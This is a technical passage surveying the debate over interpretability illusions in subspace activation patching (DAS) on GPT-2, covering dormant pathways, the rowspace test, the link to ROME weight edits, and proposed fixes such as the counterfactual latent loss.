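Patching v gives the same output as patching unit 3 for every pair of inputs, because the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. An experimenter who scored only the outputs would give both directions 100%. But after the patch along v, unit 3 still holds the base value of 1, and the other 4 in the output comes from unit 2. Unit 2 is zero on every real input, so no input puts the network in the state (3, 2, 1).

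*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats departures from the range of ordinary states as harmless to many claims when they lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, and as potentially harmful when they activate hidden pathways. In the toy network, the extra 2 in unit 1 is harmless, while the 2 in unit 2 activates the hidden pathway.

Patching units 1 and 2 together does not change the output, even though the plane they span contains v. The plane also contains (1, −1, 0)/√2, and patching that direction moves the output by −4, which cancels the +4 from v. One could therefore equally describe the network as having two directions that both carry x and whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible. They also show that if the hidden layer is rotated so that v becomes one of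 its axes, v takes over the role of unit 3 and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either basis.

They answer that the toy labels are only for illustration. In a transformer, the rotation that would make the suspicious direction look natural must mix the neurons of an MLP layer with the contents of the residual stream. They treat the boundaries between components as real because many studies find that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. The claim that the pathway is an illusion depends on this assumption.

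### Why MLP layers invite the problem

The down-projections of GPT-2 Small map 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Like those of Pythia-1b, they discard at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activity, which is 2,304 in GPT-2 Small. The discarded dimensions form the *nullspace* of the down-projection. The directions orthogonal to the nullspace form the *rowspace*, and only the part of the neurons' activity in the rowspace reaches the output.

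Suppose an early attention head writes a feature into the residual stream along some direction, a later head reads it there, and an MLP layer between them plays no part in the task. Both components of the mixture should still be present in that layer. The dormant component exists because the down-projection has full rank, so it can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one the feature uses. Some pattern of neuron values would therefore write the feature, and that pattern should hardly vary with the feature in a layer that does not handle it. The disconnected component exists because the layer computes its neurons from the residual stream, which contains the feature. The neurons will therefore vary with the feature even if the layer does nothing useful with it, and some of that variation will fall in the down-projection's nullspace.

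Makelov and colleagues checked these steps on GPT-2 Small. The weight matrices into and out of its MLP layers have almost all their singular values well away from zero, which supports full rank. It is harder to check whether a feature survives the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. They compared distances and angles between neuron activations before the nonlinearity with those afterwards, inside the nullspace, and the two agreed closely (r² of about 0.8 or more) in every layer but the first. They prove that if the geometry survived perfectly, two groups of inputs that a flat boundary can separate before the nonlinearity would remain separable after it. Because the agreement is imperfect, the proof gives only a reason to expect this.

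To test separability directly, a further experiment added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell which from the resulting neuron activity. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the shift was 10% of the state's length, and still 83% of the time when it was 0.1%. So the activity of an MLP layer's neurons reflects even faint features of the residual stream, including ones that have no meaning in the model.

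### Indirect object identification

For a real case, they chose indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this task. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), the S-inhibition heads, add a signal at the last token. The main part of this signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads.

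The position signal is binary, so a single direction could plausibly hold it. Swapping the opening names to "John and Mary" reverses the signal but leaves the answer as "Mary". Patching the reversed signal into the original sentence should therefore make the name movers attend to the wrong name and the model answer "John".

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP at the last token, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They trained on several hundred pairs of sentences. In half of the pairs, base and source had the same two names, and in the other half all four names were different. Training maximised the logit difference (the log odds) between the name that would be correct given the source's position signal and the other name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a sentence template absent from training.

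On the test sentences, the unpatched model favoured the correct name by an average logit difference of about 3.3. The paper's main score, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), is

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it).

If a patch lowers the difference from 3.3 to 1.65, FLDD is 50%. At 100% the model has no preference between the names, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one. A negative score means that the patch made the model more confident in the right name. The last column below gives the share of predictions that the patch flipped to the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues report these results:

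| What they patched in layer 8 | FLDD | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
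| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching one direction in the layer's 3,072-dimensional space removed almost half of the model's preference, while patching all 3,072 dimensions slightly strengthened it. The layer as a whole does not pass on the position signal, so the effect must come from some property of that one direction.

One of the two tests Makelov and colleagues apply is the rowspace test, which splits the learned direction v into a nullspace part and a rowspace part and patches only the rowspace part. The full patch changes the layer's output by (v·Δ)Wv, where W is the down-projection and Δ is the source's neuron values minus the base's. The nullspace part of v contributes nothing to Wv, but it does contribute to v·Δ, so it can change how much the patch writes to the output. If the effect survives when the nullspace part is removed, that is evidence against a dormant pathway.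 For the MLP direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

The other test compares how widely ordinary inputs spread along the two parts. For a faithful direction, the rowspace part should separate sentences with opposite position signals. If the pathway is dormant, most of the separation should be along the nullspace part. The MLP direction showed this second pattern, though its rowspace part was not perfectly constant, which fits the 13.5% that remained. The rowspace part had a length of about 0.75 and the nullspace part about 0.65, close to the 0.71 each that the equal-parts result predicts.

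Without the patch, the MLP layer's output along the direction that steers the name movers hardly depended on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended on the order strongly and with the opposite sign. Since the residual stream bypasses the MLP, the heads' original signal was still present, and the patched layer added an opposing one. The toy network's output likewise comes from an untouched unit 3 and a newly active unit 2.

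The patch has an effect of 46.7% but flips only 4.2% of answers, and Wu and colleagues take the low flip rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write the position signal and that no single component should be expected to overturn it. Three components with an effect of this size would flip the answer. This seems fair as a reading of FLDD, but the clearest example of a dormant pathway in the IOI task still rarely changes the model's answer.

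Further experiments make it unlikely that the MLP direction is a quirk of one training run. A 100-dimensional subspace at the same place reached 62% FLDD and flipped 13% of predictions. Splitting each of its 100 axes into nullspace and rowspace parts and patching all 200 resulting directions reduced the score to 17%. The larger subspace contains the smaller one but has less effect, just as the plane of units 1 and 2 has less effect than v. In the residual stream, the same treatment barely changed the score, at 200% against 190%.

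In the most telling check, they drew random weights for an MLP, scaled to give outputs of the same size as layer 8's, and trained a DAS direction on its neurons. Then they added the change that the patch made in the random MLP's output to the real layer's output. This direction lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer. The random MLP has learned nothing about names, but like layer 8 it sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. When they trained directions at every layer of the unmodified model, the effect peaked at layer 8 and was also high in neighbouring layers, where some of the same heads operate.

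### A direction that passes the checks

DAS on the residual stream did much better, flipping 74.8% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues argue that the direction it found is faithful to the model's computation, and their argument illustrates what they think a success should look like.

The rowspace test does not carry over directly, because the components after layer 8 together read every direction of the residual stream, which leaves no strict nullspace to remove. As a proxy, they used the query matrices of the three name mover heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out. These matrices determine where the heads attend, and together they read 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about half its length in that part of the space, while the DAS direction had 91%. Patching only this part of the DAS direction still gave an FLDD of 127.5%, so the effect does not depend on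 the part that the name movers' queries do not read.

They then derived a direction without using the model's answers. For many test sentences, they computed the gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the two names, with respect to the residual stream after layer 8. The average of these gradients, scaled to length one, is the direction along which a small change shifts this difference most on average. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions in this space. Optimising on outputs alone and calculating from attention scores alone therefore gave similar directions. Both directions clearly separated the two kinds of sentence on ordinary inputs.

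The gradient direction was weaker, flipping 45.1% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues conjecture that the DAS direction also influences other heads, such as the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues described. The DAS direction outperformed whole-state patching at the same site (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this sort of excess largely to training objectives.

To find out where the direction gets its value, they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer writes along it. Among the heads, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts for the two kinds of sentence, as the known circuit predicts. The layer 8 MLP does not write to this direction during the task, although patching its DAS direction makes it do so. Retraining gave stable solutions in the residual stream, even when DAS had access to only some of the S-inhibition heads. They also examined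 the direction on ordinary web text, but report only representative examples and no overall score.

Makelov and colleagues also trust the residual stream because no earlier signal at the last token can bypass a patch there, whereas the heads' signal can bypass the MLP. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the toy network's hidden layer is also a bottleneck and patching the mixed direction still succeeds there. Patching at a bottleneck replaces the only copy of whatever lies along the direction, but the direction itself can still be mixed. Most of the support for the residual direction therefore comes from the other checks, above all the match with the gradient and the finding about the S-inhibition heads. Both checks relied on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out by hand, and nobody has such a circuit for most concepts in most models.

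### Factual recall

The second experiment tests factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To try to make it complete the first prompt with "Rome", Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in the space of MLP neuron activations from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Eiffel Tower". From CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to models' knowledge, they kept the facts that the model recalled correctly and formed 40 pairs from 8 kinds of relation. For each pair, they used DAS to search for the direction that most increased the new answer's logit relative to the old one's.

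The pattern was sharper than in the IOI task. Patching along the learned directions often changed the fact the model recalled, but the effect disappeared when the patch used only the rowspace part, and patching the whole MLP layer hardly affected the logits. The peer-reviewed version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds that the difference between the two subjects' neuron values had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part of the direction and only about 0.4 with the rowspace part. Most of the variation the patch exploited was therefore variation the model cannot use.

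Each of these directions had to work for only one pair of facts, which DAS saw in training. Wu and colleagues object to this setup, and geometry gives their objection some support. For one base state and one source state, the states that patching a single direction can produce form a sphere whose diameter runs from one state to the other. An MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and a sphere in that many dimensions contains a great variety of states. DAS needs to find only one that makes the later layers output "Rome". In the IOI task, by contrast, a direction had to work for many sentences, including unseen ones. The factual experiment is better evidence that such directions exist than that one would mislead a careful user of DAS.

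### The link to editing a model's weights

The factual experiment also connects patching to ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues for overwriting a fact in a model. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column a and a row cᵀ, to the down-projection W of one MLP layer. The edit makes the layer produce a chosen output when it receives the neuron values for a particular subject, and otherwise changes the layer as little as possible.

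Makelov and colleagues prove that any patch along one direction v of MLP neurons has a matching rank-one edit to the layer's output weights W. If the neurons have values b on the base input and s on the source input, the patch changes the layer's output by a = ((s − b)·v)Wv. For any c with c·b = 1, replacing W with W + acᵀ has the same effect on the base input, because (W + acᵀ)b = Wb + a. There is a formula for the c that meets this condition and disturbs other inputs least.

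The weight edit matches the patch only at that token of that input. In the toy network, the patch from 5 into 1 adds 4 to the output, so a = 4. For any c with c·(1, 0, 1) = 1, the edited network outputs x + 4x = 5x. For an input of 1, it outputs 5, as the patch does. For an input of 2, it outputs 10, while patching from 5 would still give 5. A weight edit also acts on every token of the text, while the patch acts on one. When Makelov and colleagues applied the corresponding edits to GPT-2 XL, the changes in logits and the success rates nevertheless tracked those of the patches closely.

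A ROME edit can be converted back to a patch only approximately. The column and row of the edit can have any length, while the direction in a patch has length one, which limits how much the patch can write. The researchers therefore allowed v to have any length and moved the neuron values' component along v toward zero, replacing h by h − (v·h)v. This is a rank-one edit with Wv as the column and −v as the row. To imitate a given ROME edit, they chose the rowspace part of v so that the layer would write in the same direction as ROME. They used the nullspace part, which was still free, to make the intervention respond to the same inputs.

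In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the imitation behaved much like ROME. Success was measured by the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. Without the nullspace part of v, every score fell below 0.001. That part writes nothing itself, but it is needed because it determines when the rest of v writes.

This may explain why, as Hase and colleagues reported, ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. If a layer's neurons vary with the subject and its down-projection can write toward the new answer, an edit can connect the subject to that answer even if the layer never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues do not regard this as a defect of ROME, since an edit is supposed to alter the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues scored the edits on the rewritten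 fact and on the overall disturbance to the layer, and say that a fuller test would check whether related facts change accordingly.

In the dispute over fine-tuning, the equivalence supports the critics with a precise result in at least one case. A DAS direction fitted to a single pair of facts in an MLP layer has the same effect at the patched token as a rank-one weight update, the kind LoRA trains.

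### How common is it?

The two experiments cover two tasks in two models of the same family, but Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways to be common. They describe their argument for this as informal and not proved. Studies of circuits often find components that communicate through the residual stream across several layers, while most MLP layers in between contribute little. Makelov and colleagues extend the account of MLP layers above to argue that each of these layers should contain a direction that seems to carry the feature when patched. In the subject–verb example, any MLP layer that the number signal passes by would be a candidate.

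This prediction is also Makelov and colleagues' main reason for calling the directions illusory. They think it less likely that the layer 8 MLP really represents the position signal in two subspaces that cancel each other. Cancellation does occur in language models, and they cite attention heads that work against others. But it seems unlikely that many layers have learned near-perfect cancellation between individually strong features, and a random layer yields such a direction too. If every bypassed MLP layer contains one, counting them all as real would mean that every such layer takes part in every such task.

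That reasoning supports their claim, which is only that some of these directions are spurious, but an investigator cannot use it to identify which ones. They recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, preferably the residual stream, and checking any direction it finds by means other than its effect on the output.

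## Are dormant pathways illusions or facts about the model?

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, accept that a patch can work by combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one, and they expect this to be common in MLP layers. But they object to calling it an illusion. They think finding such a direction reveals something about how the network distributes information over its neurons, and that an interpretability method should be able to find it.

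### The rowspace test on a direction both sides accept

Their main argument uses the three-unit network, where both sides agree that unit 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Wu and colleagues apply the rowspace test to it. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the nullspace contains every state with 2h₂ + h₃ = 0, and the direction splits into a nullspace part and a rowspace part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

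For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of this difference with the rowspace part is 0.8, so patching along the rowspace part adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the base state. The output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so by this test the genuine direction would count as illusory.

Wu and colleagues conclude from this example that a network's real signals will usually lie partly in a nullspace. The inputs move the hidden state along (1, 0, 1), and nothing forces that line to be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on the next layer.

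The lesson is sound, but the calculation leaves out a step of the test that Makelov and colleagues ran. They patched the subspace that the rowspace part spans, which requires rescaling that part to length one. The reply claims in a footnote that rescaling makes matters worse for the direction. Its formula for the lost effect would give that result for the rescaled vectors, but the formula assumes that the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they don't. Running the patch gives a different answer. The table shows the output for three directions, including (1, 0, 1)/√2, the line along which the network's ordinary states vary.

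| Direction patched from 5 into 1 | Output, whole direction | Output, rowspace part unscaled | Output, rowspace part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 does best, which is a worse result for the test than the one described in the reply. With rescaling, all three directions pass because a network with a single output has only one rowspace direction, so every direction that affects the output has the same rescaled rowspace part. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

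In GPT-2 Small the rowspace has 768 dimensions, and the test can fail. By the patch formula, the rescaled patch sets the state's value along the rowspace part to its value in the source run, while the full patch may go past that value. For the direction in the layer 8 MLP, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, the full patch changed the state along the rowspace part about three and a half times as much as was needed to match the source run. A large nullspace part alone would not cause this drop. If the base and source states differed only along the patched direction, the rescaled patch would keep the whole effect, however much of the direction lay in the nullspace.

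### The objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 experiments found very little. Patching in the MLP layers gave an IIA of 0.0% to 4.2%, in a model that solves the IOI task 91.6% of the time. In their own work on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, IIA stayed around 85% even on inputs outside the training domain.

They distrust the logit-difference score for the same reason. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall from about 0.02 to 0.01, a 50% decrease, although the model's behaviour is practically the same. The arithmetic is correct, but the IOI result is very different from this example. At its average logit difference, the unpatched model gave the right name odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% decrease leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. The model still favours the right name, but much less strongly.

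How much this matters depends on the score a researcher uses. Anyone who reports IIA would discard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers, so it is unlikely to mislead them. But CausalGym ranks methods by how far they shift the log odds, so a direction like this one would count in a method's favor.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. DAS trained on a single pair of facts has to match an algorithm that only returns the source's answer. Wu and colleagues point out that any model that gives that answer implements this algorithm, so a perfect score is uninformative, and many directions could probably reach it. DAS can also overfit. Makelov and colleagues found that it does when the training sentences contain few names, and Wu and colleagues used 20 names in one experiment because they expected overfitting.

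Wu and colleagues then ran the IOI task themselves, training one direction on 200 pairs of sentences at each of several sites in GPT-2 Small and testing on an unseen template. IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP neurons, compared with the 74.8% and 4.2% that Makelov and colleagues had found. Within the layer, they measured 11% at the input, 48% at the output of the attention heads and 69% after the whole layer. The attention heads add most of the information and the MLP adds almost none, as the known circuit predicts.

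So the two groups agree on where the model represents the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues also moved closer to the reply's position. Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both the reply and the peer-reviewed version of their paper. The abstract of that version attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions", which leaves open the possibility that careful interventions avoid them.

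One result in the reply suggests that careful users may face the problem too. For a different variable, the correct name itself, DAS reached an IIA of 13% at one site inside the attention layers where copying the entire state gave 0%. Wu and colleagues present this as a new alignment that DAS discovered. But the MLP direction looked suspicious because it showed the same pattern, in which intervening on part of the state succeeded even though copying all of it failed.

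### Is any basis privileged?

Better experiments would not settle the whole dispute, because the two sides also disagree about whether there is a fact as to which direction is the real one. In the toy network there isn't. Makelov and colleagues rewrite its hidden layer with three new axes:

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6, d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

On these axes an input x produces the hidden state (0.71x, −1.22x, 0), and the output weights become (1.41, 0, 1.73). The network still copies its input, but now the whole signal runs through d₁, the direction previously called illusory. The value on d₂ varies with the input but does not affect the output, while d₃ has a large output weight and is always zero. The old unit 3 becomes −0.82d₂ + 0.58d₃, a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, so someone who first saw the network on these axes would have called unit 3 illusory.

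Wu and colleagues use a milder rotation that changes only units 1 and 2. The network then computes x − x + x, with each term on its own axis. They see this as an ordinary case of one network having several correct abstractions. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, compares an algorithm and a network by how they respond to a set of interventions, and two descriptions can both match the network on every intervention in the set. Intervening on more hidden units can distinguish some descriptions, since the second axis behaves differently in the two versions, but Wu and colleagues expect complex models to keep several correct ones.

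The new axes also show why Makelov and colleagues deny that the rotation carries over to a transformer. In a transformer, units 1 and 2 correspond to two directions in the neurons of an MLP layer, and unit 3 corresponds to the residual-stream signal that bypasses the MLP. Both d₂ and d₃ contain unit 3, so each would mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that an explanation in these terms would be more complicated and less principled.

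This argument works against the claim that d₁ alone carries the signal. It is weaker against the reply's milder rotation, which stays inside the MLP layer and does not mix components. To reject the reading x − x + x, Makelov and colleagues have to rely on their point that such exact cancellation is unlikely in so many layers. They also concede that explanations based on components need not take precedence over those based on subspaces.

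The reply's own results show that restricting a subspace to individual components can be a mistake. In layer 8, DAS on any single attention head gave an IIA of 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%, because information about the order of the names is spread over many heads. All heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a subspace across heads describes something the next layer receives. By contrast, no later layer receives a sum of raw MLP neurons and the residual stream, because the neurons reach the stream only through the down-projection.

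Whether an ordinary input could produce the patched state does not depend on the basis, because a rotation relabels every state at once. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions operate by construction on the set of states that inputs can produce. That is true of the values they copy, which come from real runs, but not of the states they create. In the toy network, every ordinary state has the form (x, 0, x), and patching the mixed direction gives (3, 2, 1). Patching unit 3, the direction that both sides accept, gives (1, 0, 5), which is not an ordinary state either. If that were enough to discredit a patch, unit 3 would fail as well.

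### Harmless and pernicious departures

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant, Christopher Potts (who also co-wrote the reply to Makelov) and colleagues, examines when such departures from ordinary states matter. Geometry makes them hard to avoid. If a class of ordinary states fills a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost state with the second coordinate of the topmost state gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Mixing coordinates in this way can produce a state outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

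Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered states depart from natural ones under three methods: patching with a difference of means, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. They used earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of states into the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural states was greater than when natural states were compared with natural states. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

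A departure from normal activations doesn't affect many claims if the rest of the network ignores it, as with the stale value of unit 1 in (1, 0, 5). The same is true of a change in a variable's size when later layers use only its sign. For example, a patch may put a low value in a context where the value is normally high, but the output stays the same because the sign hasn't changed.

A departure is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural states in that context. Grant and colleagues build a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Natural class A states activate the first or the second unit, and class B states activate none of the three. Adding the difference of the two class means to a class B state changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two class B states,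 the whole effect comes from the third unit, which no natural state activates.

They test the diagnosis by moving the patched state to the nearest average of natural class A states, after which the network no longer answers A. This check has two problems. That average is the midpoint of the two class A states, which is not itself a natural state, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. The projection also removes the effect for the other class B state, even though its patch had worked through the first unit, a natural pathway.

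A hidden pathway can also affect the output in only some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a patched state gives the expected answer A in most contexts but gives C when one context value exceeds 0.75. Natural states never give C when that value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only lower values would miss the problem, and testing every context is impossible in practice.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether an intervention is harmful depends on the claim it is used to support. The patch shows that later layers of GPT-2 would respond to a certain pattern in the layer 8 MLP, and in that sense the pathway is a fact about the model, as the reply says. But the patch is misleading as evidence that the model uses that pattern to track the order of names in ordinary sentences, which is the kind of claim DAS papers usually want to make.

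### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

Their remedy adds a term to the DAS loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they average natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patched state should have, and the term penalises the patched state's distance from this average. In the toy network, the target for a patch from 5 into 1 is the natural state (5, 0, 5). The squared distance from this target is 24 after patching the mixed direction, 16 after patching unit 3, and 0 after patching (1, 0, 1)/√2, which reproduces the source state exactly. Minimising the term would therefore select (1, 0, 1)/√2 over both unit 3 and the mixed direction.

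With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the new term reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. A second experiment used artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and ten classes. Training DAS on behaviour alone gave an IIA of 0.997 and a divergence of 0.032 along those dimensions. Training only on a version of the new loss restricted to the subspaces under study gave 0.9988 and 0.007. The two solutions had almost the same IIA, but the first solution's patched states diverged from natural states more than four times as much.

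Grant and colleagues fitted alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another, where the new loss did better. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the unseen group. This is good evidence that IIA on familiar inputs misses something important, though it comes from a small synthetic network. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't single out pernicious departures, that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for classifying harm.

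*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models (models that score a language model's answers), tries to automate the classification. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies, exceeds 2. It labels a flagged component pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise.

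Both thresholds are questionable. For a Gaussian in n dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is n, so an ordinary activation with 768 coordinates has a distance of about 28, and a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly everything. The effect threshold makes a patch more likely to be called pernicious when it works. Patching unit 3 in the toy network produces an unnatural state with a full effect, so the rule would call it pernicious even though the only problem is a value that no later layer uses.

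Another response is to avoid training on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the state into subspaces that share as little information as possible. Its appendix argues that the parts of the partition behind the illusion are very highly dependent, so the method would not choose that partition. This is right in the toy network, where the values along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both equal x up to a constant factor. But units 1 and 3 are just as dependent, so the criterion would also reject the original units and select (1, 0, 1)/√2, which the counterfactual latent loss also favours. The paper also patches only in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and inspects its subspaces by hand.

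Other researchers measure how far their edits move the state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, about the range found between natural states. Edits at a neighbouring token position moved the state equally far but had much less effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it cannot exclude a dormant pathway. Moving the state by 10% of its length at right angles to itself still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995, and that change could be large for the layers that read it if the state normally never varies in that direction.

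## Why can a learned direction change the output more than replacing the whole state?

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream and layer 8 MLP. Patching along each direction lowered the model's preference for the right name more than copying the whole state at the same site did. This is puzzling because the whole state contains every direction. If the size of an effect measured how much of a concept the patched part carries, patching one direction could not have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

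Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a general explanation for such results. They define the *excess* as the difference between the effect of a learned direction and the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. They argue that this excess comes largely from the loss used to train the direction.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

We measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, for example of "are" over "is". Δ is the source state minus the base state, and w, which earlier stood for a dormant direction, is now the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. Each entry of w is the rate at which the log odds change as that coordinate of the state increases.

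Patching along a direction d of length one adds (d·Δ)d to the base state. If the later layers respond roughly linearly over that distance, the log odds change by

e(d) = (d·w)(d·Δ).

Whole-state patching adds all of Δ and changes the log odds by w·Δ. If d₁, …, dₙ are perpendicular unit directions that span the whole space, the usual expansion of a dot product gives

(d₁·w)(d₁·Δ) + … + (dₙ·w)(dₙ·Δ) = w·Δ.

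The effects of the separate directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the effects of all the other directions add up to a negative number.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Changing the input changes only the first coordinate, but the output would respond equally to a change in either coordinate.

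| Patch | Change to the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of w: (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Halfway between them: (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction: (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Replacing the state only along the halfway direction produces 0.146 less of the real change along the first coordinate than replacing the whole state, but it adds 0.354 along the second, which has the same value in both runs. The gain is larger than the loss, so the log odds rise by more than they do when the whole state is replaced. Replacing the state along the perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it subtracts the same 0.354, so the negative effect is not evidence of a mechanism in the network that opposes the concept.

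For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), and the direction halfway between w and Δ reaches it. The smallest is ½(w·Δ − |w||Δ|), and some direction produces every value in between. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, then w·Δ = |w||Δ| cos θ, and the largest effect as a multiple of the whole state's effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The multiple is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.207 when they are 45° apart, and 1.5 at 60°. It grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°.

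DAS has to use one direction d for many pairs, so the mean effect of d is the average of (d·w)(d·Δ) over the pairs. The largest and smallest possible mean effects are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). When every pair contrasts the same two answers, the gradients just before the output are almost parallel, so the formula with a single angle still works if Δ is replaced by the average change in the state.

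Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output in thirteen language models, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, and the middle half of the values ranged from 73.1° to 83.2°. At the median, the formula predicts that patching the best direction has 3.3 times the effect of replacing the whole state. At the two quartiles, it predicts 2.2 and 4.7 times. The best direction is about 40° away from the change that the input actually causes. Patching along it moves the state 59% of the way along the real change, and also sideways by 49% of that change's length.

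When Δ and w are at exactly 90°, whole-state patching has no effect to first order, so the ratio of the two effects is undefined. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching along (1, 1)/√2 still changes the log odds by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, where Δ is the disconnected direction and w is the dormant one. The best choice is the same 45-degree mixture of the two. Their definition is stricter, because no value along a disconnected direction may affect the output. On this account, a dormant pathway is one end of a continuous range, and ordinary learned directions can fall anywhere along it.

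A direction can use a dormant pathway without changing the output more than replacing the whole state does. In the three-unit network, the difference between the two hidden states, Δ, is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and the output weights w are (0, 2, 1), about 72° away. Replacing the whole state for an input of 1 with the state for an input of 5 gives an output of 5. Patching along the best direction has 2.08 times the effect and would give about 9.3. Patching along the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues called illusory, gives exactly 5.

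### When a part should exceed the whole

A learned direction can also change the output more than the whole state does when it isolates only the variable being tested. In the two-neuron network that computes "and", patching the direction for the first input flipped the answer for one pair. Patching the whole state did not, because it also changed the second input to the source's value. DAS was supposed to leave the second input alone, so its larger effect was correct.

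Whole-state patching is therefore a fair reference only when the swap is supposed to produce the source input's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz restrict their tasks to such pairs. RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, also contains pairs where a method must change one attribute and leave the others unchanged. Whole-state patching should fail on those pairs, so beating it there does not indicate a problem.

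### Which loss leads where

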